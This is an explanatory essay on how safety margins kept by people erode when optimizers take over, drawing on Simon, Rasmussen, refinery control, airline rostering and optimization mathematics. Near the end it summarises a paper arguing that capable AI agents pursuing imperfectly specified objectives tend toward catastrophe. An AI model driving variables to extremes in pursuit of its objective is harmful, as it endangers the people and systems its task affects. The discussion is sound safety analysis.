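# Safety margins when optimizers replace human judgement

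## Limits, margins and two ways of choosing

A safety margin is the distance between the point at which people run a system and a limit it must not cross. Chemical plants, aircraft, ships and power stations all run with margins. Engineers write some of these down, for instance as a rated load with an allowance already taken off. Others exist only because the people doing the work habitually stop short of a limit, though no rule requires it. When an organisation hands the work to a computer program that searches for the best result, the written limits go into the program but the habits may not, and it is unclear what then happens to the margins that depended on them.

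In an invented example, a furnace has a stated limit of 500 °C, and each extra degree earns one unit of profit a day. The operators run it at 485 °C on average, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 5 °C (a measure of how widely the daily temperatures vary around the average). The crews ended up at 485 °C without anyone having written that figure into a manual.

A *limit*, or *constraint* in mathematics, is a condition the work must meet, such as staying at or below 500 °C. Real work has several limits, and the *feasible set* is all the choices that satisfy every one of them. The furnace's *margin* is the gap between 485 °C and the 500 °C limit, and it is *informal* because no rule or model records it. A limit is *binding* when the chosen solution is exactly at the limit, so that relaxing it would improve the result. The furnace's limit would bind at 500 °C but does not at 485 °C.

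The stated limit is also distinct from the *boundary of safe operation*, the actual point beyond which the operators lose control. The 500 °C figure came from tests or a supplier's data sheet, and the furnace lining may fail at a higher or lower temperature. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to apply a version of this point to AI: accidents often happen because a controller, human or automated, works from a model of the process that does not match the process. A margin is useful partly because it covers mismatches that nobody has found yet.

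An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for the best score on an *objective*, the quantity that someone has set it to maximize or minimize. Optimizers range from linear programming, a standard planning method for problems in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line relations, to AI agents that developers train by rewarding them for high scores.

### Why people stop early

Economists traditionally modelled people as choosing the best option available. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon listed what this would require. The chooser must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and know what each option will lead to, or at least the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon found no evidence that people carry out these computations when a choice is at all complex.

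He proposed that people search through options one at a time with an *aspiration level* in mind, meaning an idea of how good an option ought to be. They take the first option that meets it. He called this *satisficing*.

Simon's standard example is the sale of a house whose owner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the owner may have to answer each before seeing the next. Simon showed that finding the best acceptance price in this case would require practically complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. An owner without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Chess illustrates how much effort a stopping rule can save. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but when he worked through two middle-game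 positions looking only for a clearly winning line, he had to examine fewer than 100.

The aspiration level itself moves. It rises when people find good options easily and falls when they do not.

Simon acknowledged that the 1955 article rested on casual observation. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), reviewed better evidence from field studies of how companies reach decisions. He also described the case that had first puzzled him, in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two officials who ran the city's playgrounds agreed on their objectives but constantly quarrelled over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each, but nobody could measure those returns. Simon called this general condition bounded rationality, a term that now covers a wide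 range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

The difference between the two ways of choosing looks small on paper. Simon pointed out that planners using linear programming distinguish between finding a feasible plan and finding the optimal one. A plan for wartime mobilisation, for example, is feasible if it needs no more workers or steel-making capacity than the economy has. The optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. A satisficer only requires the pay-off to reach a set minimum. That minimum becomes one more limit, and the satisficer accepts any plan that meets all the limits.

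Suppose the manager is content with the profit the furnace earns at 485 °C. Every temperature from 485 to 500 then satisfies the manager, and nothing in the definition of satisficing favours the lower end. If the crews bring the furnace up from cold and stop when the profit is good enough, they stop at 485, and they leave a margin only because they started from cold. A manager who asks for more profit next year will get a smaller margin under the same rule. So satisficing allows a margin but does not protect it. Simon thought that rising and falling aspirations would tend to leave only a narrow range of satisfactory options, and in the Nobel lecture he allowed that satisficing might in the long run amount to optimal choice, once the cost of searching is counted.

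In the lecture, Simon also says that people who build decision tools for real organisations can simplify the problem until they can compute its best solution, or keep more of the real problem and accept a solution that is good enough. He held that neither approach is better in general. But an optimum computed the first way is the best answer to a simplified problem, and the simplification may have removed whatever made the furnace crews stay at 485 °C.

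He mentioned in passing that there was some agreement that American firms had cut their average inventories significantly after adopting such tools, in this case formal procedures for calculating when and how much to reorder. Spare stock protects against unexpected demand, so this looks like an early case of firms using calculation to cut a margin that judgement had left in place. They could equally have been getting rid of stock they never needed, and the lecture gives no figures that would settle it.

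### How people drift to the edge

People who stop at good enough may still move toward the limits over time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) looked back at disasters such as the Bhopal and Flixborough chemical accidents, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrügge. He concluded from the court reports that the organisations had moved systematically toward an accident while trying to save money under competition, and that the disasters were not caused by coincidences of independent errors.

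His model of this movement starts from the freedom that every job leaves. A procedure cannot foresee all local conditions, so workers have to fill in the rest themselves, and in practice nobody follows instructions to the letter. (When civil servants do work strictly by the rules, it is a form of strike.)

Rasmussen drew this freedom as a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable to workers beyond the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, which for hazardous work corresponds to the boundary of safe operation. An activity can continue as long as it stays inside all three.

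Inside the space, the way people work keeps changing as conditions vary from day to day and people try out small improvements. Rasmussen compared these changes to the "Brownian movements" of the molecules in a gas. Without other influences, the changes would have no particular direction.

Two pressures push an activity toward the safety boundary. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves the activity away from economic failure; Rasmussen called this a cost gradient. Workers experiment and find easier ways of working, and this effort gradient moves the activity away from the boundary of unacceptable workload. The activity still has room to move toward the safety boundary, so it will probably migrate slowly in that direction. An accident may follow if somebody crosses the boundary at a point where the crossing can't be reversed.

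Safety campaigns push the other way, supplying what Rasmussen called a counter gradient, and they shift the line at which people believe acceptable performance ends. In his drawing, this perceived boundary lies inside the real one, and he labelled the strip between them the error margin. For the furnace, it would be the gap between the temperature at which the operators think trouble starts and the temperature at which it does. (The gap between 485 and 500 is different, since it runs from the actual operating point to the stated limit.) A campaign maintains the margin only while its pressure lasts. The pressure to cut cost and effort never stops, so the struggle for a good safety culture never ends. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the real boundaries visible to the people who work near them.

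Rasmussen argues that people fail to notice how close they are to the limit partly because well-designed plants have several layers of protection. If someone weakens one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Worse, the safe range for one person comes to depend on what other people have done elsewhere. Before the Zeebrügge accident, decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable had all narrowed the room for error, but the people who made them worked in different parts of the business and could not see their combined effect. Similarly, if a maintenance department puts off relining the furnace, the lining will fail at a lower temperature, but the control room reading is still 485 °C and the posted limit is still 500 °C.

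In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker adds a second reason. The savings from a small relaxation are immediate and easy to measure, while the safety people give up for them is very hard to measure. Each successful relaxation then becomes the starting point for the next. *Drift* is the usual name for this gradual movement of normal practice toward the boundary.

Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw assembly in the tail wore out. When the manufacturer launched the original aircraft type in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval then grew in steps, each of which made sense to the people who took it. It was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996, a new schedule of greasing every eight months brought it to about 2,550 hours at Alaska Airlines.

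The same case shows that people can operate right at a stated limit. At the accident aircraft's last wear inspection, in 1997, mechanics measured the play in the assembly at 0.040 inch, exactly the maximum the rules allowed. The rules did not make clear what to do with a part in that condition. A later measurement found less play, and six days after the first one the airline put the aircraft back into service with the old parts.

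This is a plausible account of the direction in which people move, but it is much weaker on how fast and how far they go. Rasmussen's drawing has no units, and he offered no measured rates. His cases also begin with accidents, so they exclude the possibly many organisations that drifted halfway to the boundary and stayed there.

### Three separate claims

Rasmussen's people also migrate to the boundary, so the difference between them and optimizers must lie in how each approaches it and where each stops. People get there through many small moves with a good deal of scatter, and colleagues and regulators sometimes push back. They may also feel the system respond differently as they near the edge. Rasmussen thought that people use up added margin by adapting to it. An optimizer works from its problem statement, so any reason the crews had for staying at 485 °C counts only if it affects the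 score or the feasible set.

People who worry about optimizers in hazardous work tend to make three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that the margin disappears *faster* compares how long the furnace takes to reach 500 °C after the handover with how long the crews would have taken to get there by themselves. Alaska Airlines took years to stretch its greasing intervals. A program might make the whole change on its first day, but if a manager has to approve every step of a degree or two, the pace depends on how often the manager is willing to approve one.

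A *sharper* approach to the limit has less scatter and no gradual slowing. When crews run the furnace, the temperature varies around its average, and they might also take smaller and smaller steps as it begins to worry them. Less scatter is often welcome, since a steadier furnace can run hotter without crossing the limit any more often. Evidence of a sharp approach would therefore not be enough to show that the plant had become more dangerous.

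The optimizer's way of working leaves less room for error, in the sense that the same error can have worse consequences. If the thermometer reads a few degrees low, or the lining fails a little below the stated limit, crews working at 485 °C might never find out, but a furnace running at 500 °C could be wrecked. How much worse the consequences are depends on the size of the error and on how abruptly the harm sets in beyond the boundary, not on how the furnace reached its temperature. A program that raises the temperature gradually over two years, with plenty of scatter, leaves just as little room for a bad thermometer once it settles at 500 °C as a program that gets there overnight.

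## Measuring the distance that people keep

Telling whether an optimizer has removed a margin requires knowing how large the margin was. An engineer can measure an informal margin by logging the distance to the limit on every shift for a few months, then calculating the average and spread. Engineers can easily forget to check how the distance changes under pressure, such as when prices are high or a shift is short-staffed.

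The crews run the furnace an average of 15 °C, or three standard deviations, below its 500 °C limit. If the daily temperatures follow a bell curve, the furnace will exceed the limit on about one day in 740. If the records also show that the distance shrinks to 8 °C in weeks when orders are late, the crews are giving up some of their margin when they need output, and this would not be visible in a yearly average.

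It helps to give the distance in both degrees and standard deviations. The distance in standard deviations shows how often ordinary variation will carry the furnace over the limit, and the distance in degrees shows how large an undiscovered error the margin can absorb. A change in control can increase the distance in standard deviations while reducing it in degrees. In a worked example in Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control*, better control halves the variation, and the plant then moves its target one old standard deviation closer to the limit. A plant that started *k* standard deviations from its limit ends up 2(*k* − 1) new standard deviations away, which is more than before whenever *k* is greater than 2.

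The furnace would run at an average of 490 °C with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. The average would be four standard deviations from the limit, so crossings would become much rarer. But if the thermometer read 12 °C low, the true average would have been 497 °C at the old setting, just inside the limit, and would be 502 °C at the new one, outside it. According to the article, real variations also never follow the bell curve, and plants are typically harder to control close to their limits.

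### Refinery operators and the comfort zone

Oil refineries offer the best comparison, because software called *model predictive control* now runs equipment that people used to run. Engineers first change the plant's settings one at a time, record how the temperatures, pressures and product qualities respond, and fit a model to the results. The controller uses the model to predict where the plant is heading and calculates a series of adjustments. It makes only the first adjustment, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings, typically every minute. A second calculation, usually a linear program, works out how to move the plant to the desired limits and keep it there, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*.

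People in the industry call the operators' informal margin a comfort zone. *Making Advanced Process Control Practical* (2013), a blog post from the automation company Emerson, says it is human nature to stay inside one. In *Maximizing process production rates using permanent constraints*, a patent that belonged to the engineering firm M.W. Kellogg, Lim, McAnally and Stewart wrote that comfort levels can vary drastically between operators and can lie well short of what the equipment can do. They attributed this to the limits of human data processing, and one aim of their invention was to minimize comfort zones. Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012) quotes Richard McCormick of Mick Automation, a firm that installs model predictive controllers, as saying that this kind of control removes the operators' "safety cushion", whose size depends on their knowledge and experience.

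All of these people had something to sell, and none of them gave a measured distance. A seller gains by describing the margin as a human weakness that costs the customer money. Their explanation is still plausible, given how little operators used to know. *The importance of first-principles, model-based steady-state gain calculations in model predictive control* (Tran, Varvarezos and Nasir, 2005) describes the traditional routine, in which operators followed product quality through laboratory results that came four hours apart and were already four hours old. With results that old, operators have to leave room for whatever the plant has done since the sample. Software that estimates the quality every minute from temperatures and pressures removes much of that need.

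The clearest before-and-after figures come from a refinery in Izmit, Turkey. *Model Predictive Control of a Crude Distillation Unit*, by Kemaloğlu, Kuzu and colleagues, describes a controller that they and their employer, the refinery's owner, put on one of its crude oil units, which separates crude into products such as naphtha and kerosene. The margin here is the gap between the kerosene's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, and the minimum it must stay above. Letting some of the lighter naphtha into the kerosene yields more kerosene but lowers the flash point. The engineers gave the controller an economic function to minimize whenever the plant was meeting its control targets, and wrote it so that the controller would make as much kerosene as possible and bring the flash point close to its minimum.

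Kerosene made up 14.7 per cent of the feed in the five weeks before the controller started and 16.4 per cent in four weeks afterwards. The average flash point moved 0.47 °C toward the limit, and its standard deviation fell from 1.34 °C to 1.163 °C. The density of the crude was practically the same in both periods.

So the margin did shrink, by about a third of the old standard deviation. If the operators had been keeping the kerosene more than about 3.6 °C from the limit, the drop in variation would outweigh the smaller margin, and the kerosene would cross the limit less often. With a smaller starting distance, it would cross more often. The comparison covers nine weeks on one unit, the people who ran the project reported it, and the half-degree change in flash point may not account for all the extra kerosene.

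Yip, Landells and Mackay (1994), of Singapore Refining and BP, describe a simpler scheme on a crude unit in Singapore. The software estimated product qualities from plant readings and adjusted the unit accordingly, without a full predictive controller. The unit was designed for 130,000 barrels a day. After early tests, the team capped the feed at 138,000, but with the new controls the unit later reached 146,000, 12 per cent above design. With heavier crudes it commonly ran at the limits of the equipment, such as the oxygen level in the furnace or how far certain valves could open. The design figure had evidently contained some slack, and the controls let the refinery use it. To check whether running at the physical limits was worthwhile, the team compared throughput with daily profit. They concluded that it could lose money only if the profit on each barrel fell below a third of its normal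 level.

The Singapore team also describe how people create a margin without deciding to. Staff tended to react sharply to single laboratory results, which increased "giveaway", the industry's word for quality beyond what the specification requires.

People can also use up a design margin without an optimizer. The crude unit that Tran and colleagues studied, at a Petronas refinery in Melaka, Malaysia, had a design capacity of 100,000 barrels a day and typically ran 10 to 15 per cent above it, apparently before the controller was installed. Tran and colleagues report an average profit of $1,298 an hour with the controller on and $1,245 with it off, a difference of 4.3 per cent. Two of the three authors worked for AspenTech, which sells the software. Profit is also an indirect measure of a margin, and the hours with the controller off may have been unusual ones, when profit would have been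 lower anyway.

Engineers sum up the method as "Narrow the variance, shift the target". AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, points out that control specialists do only the first part, since operations staff are responsible for the target. This division of responsibility matters when deciding what the software caused. At Izmit, the engineers chose to write the approach to the limit into the economic function. In Singapore, a control engineer managed the changes of target, and Yip and colleagues suspected that results slipped in December 1993 partly because that engineer had less time for the unit. Operators there could also switch off part of the scheme, and generally did when a much heavier crude arrived. A refinery could install such a controller without changing any target, and so keep its whole margin with less variation. Few refineries are likely to do this,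 because they would give up most of the profit that justified the purchase.

McCormick raised a different worry, that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the settings once the controller is out of service. He also said that model predictive control is not meant for abnormal situations. If he is right, the people who take over in an emergency start closer to the limits than they used to, and with less practice. Hebert gives no measurements of this either, though McCormick was speaking against his own commercial interest here.

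### Crew rosters and duty-time rules

Airline crew planning has exact limits, because regulators cap the hours that pilots and cabin crew may work in a day, a week and longer periods. Airlines use optimizers to build *pairings*, sequences of flights that start and end at a crew's home base, and to combine them into rosters. The optimizer searches for the cheapest plan that breaks no rule, and a duty that ends two minutes inside the limit is as acceptable as one that ends two hours inside it.

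*Appendix 1 to Opinion 04/2012* (European Aviation Safety Agency, 2012) assesses a proposed cap of 110 duty hours in 14 days and includes the airlines' own estimates of how much their crews worked. Crews at traditional network airlines and cargo airlines tended to work between 60 and 110 hours, and those at regional airlines between 70 and 110. Charter airlines reached the existing maximum of 120 in the holiday season. Low-cost airlines ran stable patterns, such as five days on and four days off, and the agency expected the new cap to have no significant effect on them.

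These ranges were supplied by interested companies, so they give neither an average nor a spread, but they show very different margins under the same European rules. Network, cargo, charter and low-cost airlines can all buy rostering software, so the differences probably have other causes. EASA's account suggests business models and labour agreements. A charter airline earns its money in a few peak months, so it has a strong reason to use every legal hour in them. Some network airlines had agreed with their unions on a limit of 55 hours a week, which kept their crews at or below 110 hours in 14 days even if the law allowed more.

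The agreements also make it harder to judge whether the legal limits are safe. EASA searched European records from 2000 to 2010 for accidents and serious incidents whose reports mentioned crew fatigue. It found eight serious incidents and two accidents, both involving crews who had worked outside the legal limits. EASA noted that the numbers could be low because many airlines followed agreements stricter than the law, and that crews tend to under-report fatigue. The record may therefore mostly describe crews who were well inside the limits, and it is weak evidence about crews who work right up to them. Some parties EASA consulted expected airlines to use the new rules as an argument for weakening the agreements. EASA replied that a safety regulation had no authority over that.

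Jeppesen's *Fatigue Risk Management System*, a guide from a company that sells crew optimizers, describes flights that airlines retime to come in just below the duty limits, so that two pilots can operate them instead of three. In one example, a crew reports for duty at 17:00 and lands 11 hours later, at night, at a difficult airport. According to the guide, there is no good way to roster such a flight with two pilots. The people who set the flight schedule choose these times before the crew optimizer runs, and some assume that crew planners will somehow manage the fatigue afterwards.

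Airlines sometimes respond to fatigue by adding rules, but Jeppesen warns that a good optimizer may get round a new rule in ways that raise the risk in cases the rule does not cover. The guide suggests testing for this by reversing the fatigue penalty, so that the optimizer searches for the most tiring rosters the rules allow.

Jeppesen also recommends buffers, mainly to stop one delay from disrupting many rosters. For example, a duty before a single day off must end at least 90 minutes before midnight. The guide says that overly protective buffers can be very expensive, and that airlines find it much easier to add buffers than to notice when they have too many. On the day of operation, only the regulator's limits remain "sacred". Staff can discuss union rules with the crew and break them if necessary, so people under pressure can give up the agreed margin until only the legal limit is left.

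CHIRP's *Rostering and Duty Periods*, from a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, says that some airlines have been approaching the maximum hours much more frequently since the Covid pandemic. One pilot complained that the limits "are not called Flight Time Targets". Another had rarely felt the need to nap at the controls before the pandemic but now found it necessary on every night flight. CHIRP says airlines should approach the maximum only infrequently, and that "it's legal" is not a mature way to manage fatigue. It doesn't give the number of rosters affected, and pilots who write to such a programme are unlikely to be typical.

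CHIRP blames pressure on resources after the pandemic and does not mention optimizers. Airlines had been using rostering optimizers for decades by then, so the software alone cannot explain the timing, but a shortage of crew can. When an airline has plenty of pilots, its cheapest roster may leave most of them well inside the limits, but when it has too few, the same program has to use nearly every legal hour. Management decides how many pilots to employ, which flights to sell and which buffers to keep. The software probably finds legal combinations that a human scheduler would have missed, so an understaffed airline can run closer to the limits across its whole roster before it has to cancel a flight.

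### Spare fuel and spacing between aircraft

A dispatcher's margin is easier to isolate, because an airline records both the fuel that the rules require for a flight and the fuel on board at departure. The margin is the difference between the two. Megan Ryerson and colleagues (2015) studied a large American airline and estimated that about 1 per cent of the fuel burned on an average flight went on carrying contingency fuel beyond a reasonable buffer. Dispatchers have good reason to load extra fuel, since they may have to answer for a diversion and do not pay the fuel bill.

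Near an airport, two aircraft on radar must typically stay at least three nautical miles apart, and farther if the leading one is heavy. Air traffic controllers usually aim somewhat above the minimum, because the gap on final approach shrinks as the leading aircraft slows down to land. Radar tracks record every gap, so an analyst could compare quiet hours with busy ones to see how much of the extra distance controllers give up when a queue builds. The analyst would have to leave out gaps that are wide only because no other aircraft was waiting to land.

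### People who use the margin up

People who keep a safety margin are not necessarily cautious by nature. Rasmussen cited research in which road users compensated for safety improvements, including anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this *risk homeostasis*, meaning that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive stable. Another researcher, Taylor, thought that drivers try to keep their arousal constant and speed up when the road is too easy.

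Rasmussen thought people respond to how a car or machine behaves as they approach the point of losing control, and that they settle close to that point. He doubted that they respond to anything as abstract as risk. If he was right, added margin does little for safety, which depends instead on how easily people can recover when they go too far. Suppose engineers give a furnace a lining that withstands higher temperatures, and the crews respond by running it hotter. If the old lining gave an hour's warning before it failed and the new one cracks without warning, the furnace is now more dangerous.

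Rasmussen says that adaptation "frequently" compensates for safety measures, but this doesn't establish how much of the benefit is typically lost. Drivers might lose half the safety benefit of better brakes by driving less cautiously and still be safer than before. The same research can also be evidence that people keep margins. A driver with anti-lock brakes may follow the next car more closely, but still keeps enough distance that a collision doesn't feel likely.

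People go much closer to a limit when it is a number on a form. Emmanuel Saez (2010) found that the incomes Americans report to the tax authorities cluster around the point at which the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low earners, reaches its maximum. The clustering occurred only among the self-employed, who have far more control than employees over the figure they report. In France, a set of labour regulations begins to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size.

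A firm faces no danger when it hires its fiftieth worker. The owner knows the threshold and the number of staff exactly, and loses nothing by stopping at 49. Duty-time limits are much like this, because a planner knows them to the minute, can schedule to the minute, and any tiredness affects someone else.

### When people keep a margin

A small calculation with the furnace shows why the refinery operator and the French employer behave so differently. Suppose an operator gains a reward *g* for each extra degree and suffers a loss *L* on every day the furnace exceeds 500 °C. The daily temperature varies around its average with standard deviation σ. Raising the average by one degree earns *g*, but it also increases the chance of a crossing. The best average is the one at which the extra expected loss equals the extra reward. If the temperatures follow the bell curve, the operator should stay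 *z* standard deviations below the limit, where

φ(*z*) = σ*g* / *L*

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. With *g* equal to 1 and σ equal to 5 °C, the crews' actual margin of 15 °C is the best choice if a crossing costs about 1,130 units. So a margin of this size could be the result of a sensible trade-off, with no timidity involved.

Of the three quantities, uncertainty has the largest effect on how far people stay from a limit. Halving the standard deviation shrinks the best margin from 15 °C to about 8 °C, while halving the loss from a crossing or doubling the reward shrinks it only to about 14 °C. People can be uncertain about where the limit is or about where the plant is at the moment. Refinery operators who waited four hours for a laboratory result had the second problem. An employer who counts to 49 has neither and needs no margin.

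The loss and the reward also differ from one party to another. An operator who wrecks a furnace may lose their job, while the profit from running it a degree hotter goes to the company. For the operator, *L* is large and *g* is small, so the operator's best margin is wider than the company's. A crew that has already met its production target may gain nothing from another degree, which is how Simon's satisficing can leave a wide margin. A charter airline's best margin in August is narrow, because the airline earns a lot from the last hour its crews can legally work, while the crews bear most of the fatigue.

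An optimizer that takes over the furnace will usually have better measurements than the crews had, its objective will give full credit for the last degree, and it will have no job to lose. On this account, each of these changes makes the margin smaller, though steadier control may justify part of the reduction.

The calculation also depends on who estimates σ. An engineer who sets up a controller from temperature records will estimate 5 °C. An experienced operator may distrust the thermometer and allow for another 5 °C of error in it. If the two sources of error are independent, they combine to a standard deviation of about 7 °C, and with the same reward and loss the best margin grows from 15 °C to about 20 °C. The temperature records do not show the operator's doubt, so the controller will leave out the extra 5 °C of margin unless somebody asks the operator and enters the answer.

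## Working out where an optimizer will stop

Before switching a controller on, an engineer can often work out whether it will leave a safety margin. The calculation assumes an exact optimizer, one that finds the best score its problem statement allows. Trained networks may fall short of that score, and only experiments can show by how much, but the exact case shows which parts of a problem statement create a margin and which remove it.

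### Why linear programs end up in corners

Take a plant that makes two products, in weekly quantities *x* and *y*. A unit of the first earns 3 and a unit of the second earns 2. Each unit of either product needs an hour of mixing, and the mixers have 100 hours. The first product also needs two hours in the ovens and the second needs one, and the ovens have 150 hours. The planner's linear program is

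maximize 3*x* + 2*y*
subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 100, 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0

The feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (75, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 100). The plans at those corners earn 0, 225, 250 and 200. The best is (50, 50), which uses every available hour of both machines.

The planner can ignore all the plans between the corners, for a simple reason. If a plan is strictly inside the figure, the plant could make slightly more of something and earn more, so that plan is not the best. If a plan is partway along an edge, the score changes at a constant rate along that edge, because everything in the problem is a straight line. So the score rises in one direction or stays the same in both, and the planner can slide to one end without losing anything. If the problem has a best plan at all, then some corner is at least as good as every other plan. (A problem has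 no best plan if its limits leave open a direction in which the score grows forever.)

The same argument works with more than two quantities. From any plan that is not a corner, the planner can move both ways along some line. They can follow it in a direction that doesn't make the plan worse until they reach a limit, then repeat this with one more limit binding until the plan is at a corner. With *n* quantities to choose, at least *n* limits bind at a corner. Many of these just require that a quantity not be negative, which binds for every product the plant doesn't make, but a large plan can still reach many other limits at once.

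### What a margin costs

The *shadow price* of a limit is how much the best score rises when the limit is relaxed by one unit. With 101 hours of mixing, the best plan is (49, 52), which earns 251, up from 250. With 151 hours in the ovens, it is (51, 49), which also earns 251. Both shadow prices are therefore 1. Amaldi's *Foundations of Operations Research* defines the shadow price as the most a company would pay for one more unit of the resource.

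The prices also prove that no better plan exists. The profit 3*x* + 2*y* equals (*x* + *y*) + (2*x* + *y*), and the limits cap these two parts at 100 and 150, so no feasible plan can earn more than 250.

A shadow price also shows how much profit a safety margin gives up. Suppose a cautious manager has been making 45 of each product, which leaves 10 hours free on the mixers and 15 in the ovens. That plan earns 225, which is 25 less than the optimum. The difference is the value of the 25 spare hours at a shadow price of 1 each. The program's output lists the price of each spare hour but not the problems that the spare hours protected the plant from.

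If the warehouse can hold at most 60 units of the second product, the planner has to add the limit *y* ≤ 60. The best plan makes only 50, so this limit has 10 units of room and its shadow price is zero, since a bigger warehouse would earn nothing. This is an instance of *complementary slackness*. For every limit *i*,

λᵢ × (*b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) = 0

where λᵢ is the shadow price, *b*ᵢ is the limit and *u*ᵢ is how much of it the best plan uses. One of the two factors has to be zero, so a limit with room to spare has no price, and a limit with a price has no room to spare. LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a guide to optimization software, prints a typical case. Two limits have no slack and prices of 5 and 15, and a third has 20 units of slack and a price of 0.

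A linear program leaves a safety margin only where the margin doesn't worsen the objective. That margin may be very large, but it has nothing to do with where the danger is.

The best corner also stays the same when profits change, up to a point. If the profit on the first product rises from 3 to 3.9, a human planner might push the ovens a bit harder. The linear program stays at (50, 50), because it was already using every hour. At 4.1 it jumps to (75, 0), which drops the second product and leaves 25 hours of mixing unused. This matters in practice because planners rarely know all the figures in a linear program with certainty, as Jensen and Bard point out in *Sensitivity Analysis*.

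### Limits that do not bind

Outside linear programming, the general rule is that a limit binds if the objective is still improving when the optimizer reaches it. Each extra degree of furnace temperature adds one unit of daily profit, even at 500 °C, so an optimizer with a stated limit of 500 °C stops at exactly 500 °C. The shadow price of the limit is one unit of daily profit per degree.

A furnace with rising fuel costs might behave differently. Say that the extra profit from one more degree at temperature *t*, anywhere above 480 °C, is

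1 − (*t* − 480)/12

The gain falls to zero at 492 °C. Going higher would lose money, so the optimizer stops there, 8 °C short of the limit. Mathematicians call this an *interior optimum*.

Diminishing returns don't guarantee a safety margin. If fuel got cheaper and the 12 in the formula became 30, raising the temperature would keep adding value up to 510 °C. At the 500 °C limit, another degree would still be worth a third of a unit, so the optimizer would again run at the limit and the 8-degree margin would disappear. Nobody chose that margin for safety, and a plant that relied on it would lose it because of a change in the fuel market.

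Some limits have no effect because the optimizer reaches another one first. If the burners can't heat the furnace past 470 °C, the 500 °C limit has a shadow price of zero, and an engineer could delete it from the program without changing the result. The limit would start to matter if somebody installed burners that could heat the furnace past 500 °C.

### Putting a price on crossing the limit

The example so far assumes that the optimizer controls the temperature exactly. In a real furnace the temperature varies, and the result depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to each day. Suppose that automatic control has reduced the daily standard deviation to 2 °C, from 5 °C when the crews ran the furnace. If the program limits only the average, the optimizer sets the average to 500 °C, which meets every condition it was given, but the furnace is over 500 °C on half of all days.

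The engineers could instead charge the optimizer an amount *L* for each day above 500 °C. If *m* is the average temperature it sets, the expected daily score is

*m* − *L* × (probability that the day's temperature exceeds 500)

The best setting follows from the same condition as the operator's best margin, now with a reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2:

1 = (*L*/2) × φ((500 − *m*)/2)

A charge of 100 gives a setting of about 495.1 °C, and the furnace exceeds the limit on about one day in 140. A charge of 1,000 gives about 493.5 °C, and the furnace exceeds the limit about once in five years. The tenfold increase in the charge adds only 1.6 °C of margin because so few days fall in the tail of a bell curve.

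An exact optimizer will therefore keep a margin, without habits or a fear of losing its job, if its objective includes an adequate penalty for the risk. But it won't necessarily keep the margin that people kept. A penalty of about 1,130 units per crossing would justify the crews' 15 °C margin. With the same penalty, steadier control lets the optimizer settle at about 493.4 °C, which removes more than half of that margin and leads to a crossing on about one day in 2,000.

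If the charge is too low, the optimizer may ignore the limit completely. At *L* = 20, the equation gives about 496.7 °C, where the expected score is 495.7. But the charge is the same however far the furnace goes over the limit, so once the furnace crosses it nearly every day, raising the temperature further adds almost nothing to the expected charge. If the furnace can reach 530 °C, the score there is 530 − 20 = 510, so the optimizer chooses 530 °C and incurs the charge every day.

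The switch happens abruptly, at a charge close to 35. With a charge of 36, the optimizer keeps a margin of about 4 °C, and with a charge of 34 it runs the furnace 30 °C over the limit.

Whether an optimizer finds the 530 °C solution depends on how well it searches. One that starts at 485 °C and takes only small steps will stop at 496.7 °C, because the score falls just beyond that point and doesn't begin to recover until about 503.3 °C. One that searches the whole range will find 530 °C. If a crossing really costs far more than 20, the company is better off with the weaker optimizer.

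*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result for AI agents that pursue a fixed objective which scores only outcomes and matches the designer's preferences imperfectly. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to produce a catastrophe. Restricting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. A catastrophe here means a result worse than a set threshold, which can be no higher than what the best uninformed policy would achieve, so an expensive disappointment could count as one.

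The engineers can also prevent the jump to 530 °C by charging for each degree over the limit instead of each day. With a charge of *k* per degree, the optimizer stops where the probability of a crossing is 1/*k*. A charge of 100 gives one crossing in 100 days and a setting of about 495.3 °C. Any charge above 1 per degree rules out running permanently hot, because the charge for each extra degree is then more than that degree earns.

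### What happens to things the objective leaves out

The engineers can only account for what they have thought of, which may not include the crews' unwritten reasons for staying at 485 °C. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

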